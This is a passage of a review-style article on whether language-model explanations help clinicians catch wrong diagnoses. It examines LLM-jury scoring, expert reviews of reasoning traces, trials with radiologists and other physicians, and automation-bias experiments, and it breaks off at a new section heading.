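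Bassett and colleagues did more to test their scorers, a jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) whose scores they averaged. Panels of two specialists had scored one model's output for each of the 300 patients, and the jury's reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with theirs. That was closer agreement than between the specialists themselves. When a second human panel rescored 30 of the outputs, its scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the first panel's. The jury was about one point stricter than the first panel on the five-point scale, but it ranked the outputs in roughly the same order.

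This is good evidence that models can stand in for a particular panel, but it doesn't show that the panel was right. The jury's scores might match the specialists' partly because both give higher scores to fluent, well-organised text, and a high correlation can't distinguish this from skill at finding flaws. The jury also had no access to the patients' records, so it could not have detected that a lipase of 84 had become 840 unless the reference answer mentioned the value.

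### What the reviews found

Braitsch and colleagues tested whether models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. A haematologist wrote the cases for the test so that the models could not have seen them before. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the work-up on the ward and the final choice of long-term treatment. A model started each round with a short description and could request one further item at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test, before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

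Seventeen of the models displayed full reasoning traces. These scored well on Revised-IDEA, with a mean of 8.2 out of 10 and 91% of traces reaching the threshold of 6. Models earned 91% of the available points for explaining their diagnosis, but only 77% for the summary and 78% for considering alternatives. The scoring model also checked for specific errors and found 93, in 9% of the traces. Invented findings were rare, and the most common errors were stopping the search after finding one plausible diagnosis, accepting a diagnosis before verifying it, and *anchoring*, or holding on to a first impression despite evidence against it.

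The diagnoses were much weaker than the traces. Across all 32 models, only 42% of diagnoses in the last round were fully correct. Another 47% were partly correct, typically because the model named the right cancer but not the exact subtype, which can determine the treatment. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers defined an error. They didn't count missed findings, incomplete work-ups or wrong diagnoses as errors because they measured these separately, and they judged each trace only against the information the model had at that point. By the last round, models were requesting only 26% of the items available. A model could therefore get a high score by reasoning well from a quarter of the evidence. In the pancreatitis case, this would be like a model giving a well-argued explanation without ever checking what medicines the patient was taking.

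In *Do I Trust the AI?*, physicians reviewed the reasoning in analyses of nine cases. Each case had analyses from six models and three physicians: a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a physician from another field. The reviewers tended to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 highest, with the senior specialists just behind and the physicians from other fields last. Average scores on the seven dimensions were only between 2.8 and 3.4 out of 5, and the lowest were for covering all the patient's relevant conditions.

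The same reviewers found that some correct diagnoses were inadequately supported. In a rare neurological case that most of the models and physicians failed to diagnose, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the correct disease, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not justify the answer. A clinician who judged the diagnosis by its explanation would have had good reason to reject it. Reviewers also caught errors that take clinical experience to notice. One model recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure. Fluid is a textbook treatment for some kidney failure, but it may overload a weak heart.

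These individual examples don't show how often a model's reasoning is flawed, but an older review measured this. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin et al., 2024), physicians examined the reasons GPT-4V gave for its answers to the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quizzes. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. However, its reasons were flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right, most often because it had misdescribed the image. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. The finding still matters because it shows that a model can be accurate and still give flawed reasons in a large share of cases.

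Buckley and colleagues carried out the most carefully blinded comparison. They built CaBot, a system based on o3 that searches the medical literature and writes a discussion of a case in the style of the journal's experts. Five internal medicine physicians received 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the case in the journal, and tried to tell which was which. They labelled only 16 of the 62 texts correctly. For 22 of the cases they also rated both texts, and they rated CaBot's higher on all four criteria: the quality of the list of diagnoses, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations and how engaging the text was.

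Physicians probably noticed differences between the two kinds of text but mistook CaBot's for the human one. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time, when guessing would have made them right about half the time. Buckley and colleagues conclude instead that physicians could not distinguish the two. One reviewer praised the "human speech patterns" in a discussion that CaBot had written. This is less surprising given that CaBot received two expert discussions as models of style for each case, along with instructions to avoid bullet points and concluding sections. The ratings suggest that physicians found its arguments convincing as well as natural. But the ratings pool all 22 cases, so they don't show whether CaBot's discussions were less convincing when its diagnosis was wrong, which is what a clinician would need to know.

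Physicians also seem to judge an analysis by more than its diagnosis and reasoning. *Do I Trust the AI?* modelled how the scores on the seven dimensions predicted the overall rankings. Whether the analysis seemed acceptable in real practice had the most weight, followed by the logic of the questions to the patient, and then by the accuracy of the diagnosis and the soundness of the reasoning. Reviewers could see the reference diagnosis when they ranked the analyses, so clinicians who don't know the answer may rely even more on whether an analysis seems acceptable.

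### Does sound reasoning signal a correct diagnosis?

Bassett and colleagues report a very close link between the quality of a model's diagnosis and the quality of its clinical reasoning. The jury scored the two separately for each output. Across all models and cases, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.85, and they never differed by three points or more. The researchers conclude that the models were not merely matching superficial patterns. They report 3,033 case-model pairs, but ten models and 300 patients can give at most 3,000, and their own counts of completed diagnoses add up to 2,734. This discrepancy probably makes little difference to such a strong correlation, but the way the jury scored the reasoning matters much more.

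The paper is inconsistent about what the jury saw. It says in one place that the jury had the specialists' diagnoses but not their reasoning, and in another that a model's reasoning had to match the specialists' reasoning closely to get a high score. Either way, a wrong diagnosis would tend to lower the reasoning score. If the jury had the specialists' reasoning, a model that reached a different diagnosis could hardly match it, however sensible its argument. If the jury had only the specialists' diagnoses, without the patient's record or an expert argument for comparison, it could judge the reasoning only by how coherent it seemed and whether it led to the same diagnosis.

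A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of 100 explanations are for right diagnoses, and that the quality of the argument is unrelated to whether the diagnosis is right. A scorer gives 5 points for a good argument and 3 for a bad one, then subtracts 2 if the reasoning differs from the specialists', which it always does when the diagnosis is wrong.

| | Good argument | Bad argument |
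|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 25 explanations score 5 | 25 explanations score 3 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 explanations score 3 | 25 explanations score 1 |

The rank correlation between the reasoning score and the correctness of the diagnosis is 0.71. The scoring rule alone produces this correlation, since good arguments are, by construction, no more common among right diagnoses than among wrong ones.

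In the inpatient study, the jury seems to have done something similar, forming one overall impression of each output and basing both its diagnosis and reasoning scores on it. Its reasoning scores agreed more closely with its own diagnosis scores (0.85) than with the specialists' reasoning scores (0.66). We would expect the opposite if the jury had measured reasoning as a separate quality.

Mistakes in the reference answers would strengthen the correlation further, because a model that was right where the panel was wrong would have lost points for both its diagnosis and its reasoning. Bassett and colleagues had their most senior specialists re-examine 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models had a higher average score than the original panels when measured against the senior specialists' diagnoses. This result can't be generalised to all 300 cases,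 because the 20 were chosen for extreme disagreement and the senior specialists could see both sides' diagnoses.

Human reviewers face the same difficulty. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, the reviewers could also see the reference diagnosis, and their scores for the accuracy of the diagnosis and the soundness of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation is surely real, since good reasoning should lead to the right disease more often. To tell how much is real and how much is hindsight, reviewers would have to score the reasoning before they learn the answer.

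T-FIX comes closer to such a test. Its criteria are fixed in advance for a whole task and don't depend on the right answer in a particular case, so the scoring method doesn't force a link between expert alignment and accuracy. Havaldar and colleagues applied T-FIX to six models and seven tasks, three of them medical: predicting sepsis, predicting cardiac arrest and identifying where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery. Most correlations between expert alignment and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. The researchers infer that accurate models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the score measures sound reasoning poorly, since it ignores omissions and rewards any claim on an approved topic, so the evidence against a link is weak too.

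Braitsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between reasoning scores and accuracy, although they describe the two as "decorrelated" in their abstract. The correlation is between averages for 17 models, so it means that models with better reasoning traces tended to be more accurate. That might help a hospital choose a model, but it doesn't help a clinician who already has one decide which of its explanations to doubt. The correlation between models could be high even if all of one model's explanations were equally well argued, whether right or wrong.

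*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) seems to provide evidence that reasoning and correctness are unrelated. Patel collected 750 explanations from five models for 50 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s cases. He used GPT-5.4 to turn each explanation into a graph of findings and diagnoses, connected by relations such as "supports" or "argues against". He then compared two models' graphs for the same case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

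This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.85, because the similarity of two graphs doesn't measure how good either one is. Two models can reach the right diagnosis by different sound arguments, or make the same mistake for the same bad reason. Patel also calculates that about 89% of the similarity score comes from the form of the graphs, such as the mix of "supports" and "argues against" lines, and only about 0.3% from overlap in the findings and diagnoses. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still had a similarity of 0.466. The graphs themselves seem accurate. Patel, who is a physician, checked 30 of them and found 98% of the lines correct. But the score barely reflects whether two explanations cite the same evidence, so it can't show whether models reason differently when they are wrong.

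These results leave open whether flawed reasoning is linked to wrong diagnoses. The strongest positive result comes from a scoring method that would produce a correlation even if no link existed, and the negative results come from measures that could easily miss a real one. It would be surprising if there were no link, because a model that misreads an image or misquotes a blood test should be wrong more often than one that doesn't. None of these studies measured how strong the link is for a reader who doesn't know the answer.

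### From review to verification

A review would be most useful for verification if it reported separately how often the reasoning was flawed for right and wrong predictions, because a reader needs both rates to judge whether flawed reasoning is a sign of a wrong answer. At GPT-4V's accuracy, 816 of 1,000 answers would be right and 184 wrong, and about 290 of the right ones would have flawed reasoning. If the reasoning for wrong answers were flawed just as often, flaws would not help a reader decide which answers to reject. If the reasoning for every wrong answer were flawed, a reader who rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would reject about 474 answers, including all 184 wrong ones (39%) and about 290 right ones.

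Even this best case assumes that the reader notices every flaw. Reviewers have time to look for flaws, are told to do so, and often have the right answer beside the text. If two panels of specialists can differ as much over the quality of the reasoning as they did in Johannesburg, a busy clinician is unlikely to find everything that a review finds. A review can therefore set an upper limit on how much an explanation helps people check a prediction. If specialists who know the answer can't find more flaws in the explanations for wrong predictions than in those for correct ones, clinicians who don't know it are unlikely to.

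A review also can't show what people do after they read an explanation. Asking a specialist to judge cases before and after reading the explanations would help measure this, but the result could be hard to interpret. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents REVEAL, a system that predicts from a patient's past notes whether the person will develop type 2 diabetes. A language model with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1) writes ten predictions with explanations, a smaller model scores how credible each one is, and the system takes a majority vote among the most credible. If an endocrinologist read these explanations and changed none of their initial judgements, it could be unclear what to conclude.

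The explanations may have been useless, but there are other possible reasons for this result. REVEAL was not very accurate. Given one patient who went on to develop diabetes and one who did not, it put the first at higher risk only 58% of the time on one hospital's records and 53% on another's. Guessing would give 50%, so an expert might be right to ignore the system. The explanations might also have confirmed what the endocrinologist already thought, or raised doubts too small to change a judgement. With only one reader, we can't separate the effect of the explanations from that person's confidence.

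An explanation that specialists rate as coherent, well justified and natural may be easy to check, but it may also make a wrong prediction hard to doubt. High ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. That requires an experiment with many clinicians, a known mix of right and wrong predictions, and a comparison group that sees only the predictions.

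## Do clinicians diagnose better with an explanation than with the prediction alone?

Clinicians who use a language model tend to diagnose more accurately than those who don't, but very few trials have included a group that saw the model's prediction without its reasons. Two experiments come close, one with 101 radiologists in the United States and one with 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China. The radiologists were more accurate with a step-by-step explanation than with little more than a diagnosis. The physicians in Chengdu improved when they saw a list of possible diagnoses, but seeing the reasoning behind the list did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Neither experiment shows that explanations helped anyone notice a wrong prediction, although the researchers who ran the radiology experiment conclude that they did.

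### Why trials of chatbot access don't answer the question

Most trials compare clinicians with and without access to a model. *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a model did better, on average, on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varied widely, and the risk of bias was substantial.

An early trial found that giving physicians ChatGPT made almost no difference to their diagnostic scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 American physicians ChatGPT with GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and another 25 only the references. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without, a difference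 that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

A trial like this tests the overall effect of access to the model, which includes both its predictions and its explanations. One physician may have pasted in the whole case and read a long argument, while another asked about a single symptom. If scores had risen, it would have been impossible to tell whether the predictions or the explanations were responsible. It is just as hard to interpret the fact that scores didn't rise, since the explanations might have helped some of the physicians who read them and misled others.

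A newer trial had a clearer result but the same limitation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, on difficult kidney cases. One group worked without AI. The other answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Clinicians had the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

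In the GPT-5 group, clinicians corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, and they abandoned only one of 69 right answers for a wrong suggestion. The group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 answers, and 25.4% of its first answers, or about 70, were right. The 69 therefore seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so one in 69 probably understates how often wrong suggestions misled clinicians. No group saw GPT-5's diagnoses without the rest of its output, so we can't tell what persuaded clinicians to make the 85 corrections.

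Other trials have shown clinicians a model's predictions with reasons, but never the predictions alone. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided and then again on the same day with a model's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The diagnoses, the rationale and the second look at each case could each have contributed to the improvement.

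Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring the effect of visible evidence. They showed 46 dermatology physicians answers from CORA, a system that cites medical literature, and asked whether the cited sources supported each answer. Physicians who had first answered wrongly switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 35% of the time if they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and 92% of the time otherwise.

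Physicians were therefore more likely to accept an answer when its sources looked supportive, whether the answer was right or wrong. But the experiment had no group that saw the answers without sources. Physicians who already found an answer plausible may also have rated its sources more favorably, despite instructions to rate the two separately.

### A direct comparison with radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 101 radiologists who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, in random order, from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quizzes, which are multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis. The paper dates the experiment to late November 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language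 Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same results that March, so the experiment probably took place in 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, with any errors left in.

| Group | Radiologists | Average length of output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
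|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (P = 0.15) |
| Ranked differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (P = 0.45) |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (P = 0.001) |

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true difference could be very small or quite large. Some of the standard outputs also included a short rationale, usually a paraphrase of the case, so strictly speaking the experiment compares a full explanation with a minimal one rather than with the prediction alone.

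The radiologists with the ranked differential were 9.7 points less accurate than those with a chain of thought, contrary to what Fok and Weld's maze argument would suggest. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and so discourage people from considering other diagnoses, such as the melanoma missing from the list in the eye cancer case. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the ranked differential, compared with four with the chain of thought, so the radiologists who saw the differential started with worse predictions.

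### Did the explanations help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped because radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning were better able to decide when to follow the model and when to override it. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), LMU Munich's announcement of the results, likewise says that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors.

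The paper reports how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, separately for right and wrong predictions and for sound and flawed explanations. For the ranked differential, the figures refer to the first diagnosis in the list.

| Group | Right prediction, sound explanation | Right prediction, flawed explanation | Wrong prediction, sound explanation | Wrong prediction, flawed explanation |
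|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked differential | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations followed 30.4% of wrong predictions. Those who saw the standard output, which included a short rationale, followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the rationale was sound. Given the group sizes, these percentages correspond to 28 of 92 answers with a chain of thought and 34 of 120 (28%) with the standard output. The radiologists who saw the full reasoning were therefore no better at rejecting wrong predictions than those who saw only a short rationale.

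The researchers' claim does hold against the ranked differential, because radiologists who saw that format followed most of the wrong predictions. But both groups had explanations, so comparing them can't show that an explanation is better than none. The comparison suggests that a ranked list is a risky way to present a wrong diagnosis, but even that is uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in different formats, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without seeing its answer.

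The data can't rule out a useful reduction in overreliance either. A simple calculation suggests that clinicians shown a chain of thought could follow wrong predictions anywhere from about 10 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than those shown the standard output. The real uncertainty is greater because the wrong predictions come from only four cases in one group and five in the other.

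The 7.2-point gain must have come from somewhere, and the same percentages show where. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 with the standard prompt. The radiologists accepted 340 of 368 right predictions (92%) in the chain-of-thought group and 320 of 360 (89%) in the standard group. As a share of all the answers in each group, including those where GPT-4 was wrong, this gives:

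chain of thought: 340 / 460 = 73.9%

standard output: 320 / 480 = 66.7%

The difference of 7.2 points accounts for the whole advantage. The share of answers in which the radiologist was right and GPT-4 was wrong was therefore practically the same in both groups.

If GPT-4 had been right in only 15 cases with the chain of thought, and radiologists had still accepted 92% of its correct predictions, the first figure would have been 69.3%. By this rough estimate, about 4.6 of the 7.2 points come from the one extra case GPT-4 got right, and the other 2.6 come from radiologists accepting correct predictions more often. Their decisions to accept or reject predictions had almost the same balanced accuracy with the chain of thought (0.81) as with the standard output (0.80).

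A clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. After ruling out pancreatitis in the woman with abdominal pain, for example, they have to think of the perforated ulcer. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have been right less than 80% of the time. Fewer than 28 of its 92 answers to the cases GPT-4 got wrong can therefore have been correct. The group rejected GPT-4's diagnosis in 64 of those answers, so more than half of its rejections must have led to a different wrong diagnosis.

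### Flaws that made no difference

Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group accepted 94.0% of correct predictions when the explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. If they had used the reasoning to check the predictions, flaws in it should have made them more suspicious. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better checking of the reasoning, but this is hard to reconcile with their own observation that the explanation's correctness had little effect on how often radiologists followed the prediction.

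Noticing the flaws would have helped readers find the wrong predictions. The percentages are consistent with eight sound and eight flawed explanations among the 16 right predictions, and all four wrong predictions had flawed explanations. A reader who spotted every flaw could have safely accepted the eight predictions with sound explanations and concentrated on the other 12, of which a third were wrong. Expert reviews left open whether flawed reasoning is a sign of a wrong diagnosis. It was in this study, but there were only 20 cases, and the people who judged the explanations presumably knew the answers.

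The radiologists still rejected about 70% of the wrong predictions. Those given the standard output also rejected about 70%, with hardly any reasoning to examine, so both groups probably relied on their own reading of the images. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, which is further evidence that people are poor judges of what improves their decisions.

### Allowing for GPT-4's own accuracy

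Because GPT-4's accuracy differed between the formats, Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where its diagnosis and its explanation were each either right in every format or wrong in every format. The percentages they report are consistent with eight of the 20 cases meeting this condition. Clinicians' accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with a chain of thought and 95.8% with a ranked differential. The chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage.

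The researchers reasonably point out that this analysis drops the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. Eight cases are also too few to rule out a gain of several points. But the analysis can't support the claim about catching errors, because accuracy was so high in all three groups that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight cases.

A second analysis, more favourable to the researchers, used all the cases in a logistic regression (a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.66 times as high with a chain of thought as with the standard output (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49), and 2.76 times as high as with a ranked differential. This is evidence that GPT-4's accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain.

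However, the regression doesn't show that radiologists caught more errors. Its outcome is whether the final diagnosis was right, which can improve just because radiologists accept more correct predictions. When GPT-4 was right, the odds that radiologists accepted its prediction were 1.5 times as high with the chain of thought. Adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right also doesn't fully adjust for difficulty, because the cases it got right could be easier in one format than in another.

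In another check, the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of GPT-4's output and the radiologists' answers, which reduced the advantage over the standard output to 2.5 points. Because length is part of what makes an explanation detailed, this adjustment may have removed some of a real effect. Together, these analyses are compatible with a modest gain, similar to the one among dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma experiment.

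### When the reasoning comes after the list

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showed the prediction and its reasons separately, one after the other. They first tested seven models on 158 admission records from their own hospital, covering nine rare blood diseases. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, including the right disease among its ten suggestions 70.3% of the time.

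The researchers then recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels, from recent residency graduates to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five cases, all with different diseases. For each case, they answered first from the record alone, again after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from o1, and a third time after seeing o1's analysis and step-by-step reasoning. They could not change earlier answers.

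Physicians scored significantly higher after seeing the list than in their first answers (P = 0.006). Their scores after reading the reasoning were also higher than at the start (P = 0.001), but not significantly different from their scores after seeing the list. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the list. The improvement was significant only among physicians who were not blood specialists, since the specialists had done well from the start.

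This result is limited evidence against explanations. With only 140 cases diagnosed, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, and the average score did rise slightly after physicians saw the reasoning. They saw it only after using the list. By then, a physician who had recognised the right disease in the list had nothing left to gain, and one who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change again. The reasoning might have helped more if physicians had seen it together with the list.

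### Why an odds ratio of 46 doesn't show that physicians were misled

Yu and colleagues also warn that o1 can mislead physicians when it is wrong. They called its output "biased" if the right disease was missing from its list. After physicians saw such a list, the odds that their answer failed to improve were 45.9 times as high as when the list included the right disease. After they read the reasoning, the odds were 54.2 times as high. The confidence intervals are very wide, from about 6 to 5,868 for the list and from about 7 to 6,921 for the reasoning.

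An answer counted as improved only if the physician reached the correct diagnosis. This was very unlikely when o1's ten suggestions didn't include the right disease, because the physician would have had to think of a rare disease that wasn't on the list. In the comparison cases, the list did include the right disease. The ratio would therefore be very large even if o1 had never misled anyone.

As an invented example, suppose the list includes the right disease in 98 of the 140 answers and lacks it in the other 42. Suppose also that nobody changes a right answer to a wrong one.

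| | Answers that improved | Answers that did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| List includes the right disease | 34 | 64 |
| List lacks the right disease | 0 | 42 |

The zero makes the ordinary odds ratio infinite, so statisticians often add half to each count:

odds ratio = (42.5 / 0.5) / (64.5 / 34.5) ≈ 45

Yu and colleagues used Firth logistic regression, which has the same effect in a simple table like this one. If the reasoning helped four more physicians recognise the right disease in the list, 38 answers would improve instead of 34. The odds ratio would rise to 54 even though the 42 answers in the bottom row stayed the same. An increase from 45.9 to 54.2 could therefore mean that the reasoning helped slightly when o1 was right, not that it did more harm when o1 was wrong.

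The odds ratios don't show how often o1 misled physicians into giving up a right answer that was missing from its list, because they combine answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same. Yu and colleagues say that performance sometimes declined, so this may well have happened. The physicians rated o1's output as much less useful when the right disease was missing, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show whether the list had misled them.

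### Reconciling the two experiments

Reasoning added 7.2 points in one experiment and made no significant difference in the other. Much of the 7.2 points probably came from GPT-4's better predictions, and the Chengdu experiment was too small to reliably detect the few points that remain, so the two results may not conflict. Clinicians in both experiments did best when the model gave them the right diagnosis, and neither experiment provides good evidence that reading the reasoning helped them recognise a wrong one.

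The results for lists are harder to reconcile, because a list of ten diagnoses helped the physicians in Chengdu while a list of five did little for the radiologists. One possible reason is that a physician who rarely sees blood diseases may not think of a very rare one unless a list names it. Most of the radiologists' cases were within the scope of a standard textbook, so they may have had trouble choosing between diagnoses they already knew.

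A better experiment would compare the same predictions with and without explanations. Researchers could have a model reason through each case once, then show some clinicians the full output and others only the final diagnosis. Or they could fix the prediction first and add a post-hoc explanation, as Xu and colleagues did in their skin-image experiment, which included primary care physicians. Each clinician should see some cases with explanations and others without, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. The researchers would report how often clinicians accepted right and wrong predictions, and how often they found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one.

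Mishra and colleagues, including Philipp Spitzer, met the most important of these conditions in their experiment on used-car prices. They generated all the advice with GPT-5.1 beforehand, so it was equally accurate with and without explanations. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, the radiologists accepted slightly more correct predictions when given explanations and rejected no more wrong ones. However, the participants in the car experiment were not professionals, and judging a price is very different from making a diagnosis.

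An experiment with clinicians would need many more wrong predictions than Spitzer and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 30% to 20%, researchers need about 290 judgements of wrong predictions in each group, and the radiology experiment had 92 and 120. If each clinician diagnosed 20 cases and the model was wrong in four, the experiment would need more than 70 clinicians per group. If the model was wrong in half of the cases, about 30 per group would be enough, or somewhat more because answers from the same clinician tend to be alike. Specialists are hard to recruit, so researchers have a good reason to plant errors instead of waiting for a model to make them.

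## What happens when the prediction is wrong and the explanation sounds right?

Clinicians often follow wrong predictions even when they see no written reasons, and a convincing explanation can make this worse. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays. When a wrong prediction came with written reasons that were mostly accurate about the image, readers agreed with it about 10 percentage points more often than when it came with no explanation. Trials of chatbots have found larger harms from wrong advice, but everyone who saw the advice could also see the reasons for it, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from the reasons.

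### Wrong predictions without written reasons

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had in fact chosen the system's predictions themselves. The first ten predictions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

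| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the prediction was right | Correct ratings when the prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the prediction was wrong, although there were only five of them. The 37-point gap includes any benefit from right predictions as well as any harm from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If the very experienced group would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly unaided, wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points, but if they would have rated only 50% correctly, the drop was less than 5 points.

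The experiment is also an imperfect baseline for studying explanations, because the radiologists had an explanation of a kind. Images of the interface in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show a heat map that could be turned off, but no sign of written reasons. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is much less accurate than those in clinical use.

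Two smaller experiments compared the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the system. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI system missed, readers made more errors of omission with the system than without it, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

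Clinicians may treat wrong advice from a colleague similarly. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### When the evidence contradicts the prediction

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting a system once they see its predictions fail, in two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. A supposed AI system labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as high or low in sensitivity to a new drug. The doctors saw these labels without explanations, decided whether to give each patient the drug, and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

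In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
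| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' treatment decisions made the labels look right. More of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug, so at the rates in the table, about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients in each group, and the average doctor left only three "high sensitivity" patients untreated. The same thing could happen in a hospital if clinicians treat everyone whom a model labels as likely to benefit, because they will rarely find out what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

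This can't fully explain the second experiment. Both groups recovered equally often and the doctors left many more patients untreated, but they still thought the useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients with the favourable label.

The task was very artificial, because the doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label, and the instructions gave them no reason to suspect it was wrong. A clinician with a full record has more information. But the experiments show that doctors can stick with a wrong prediction despite evidence against it, even without an argument for it.

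### Accurate details in support of a wrong diagnosis

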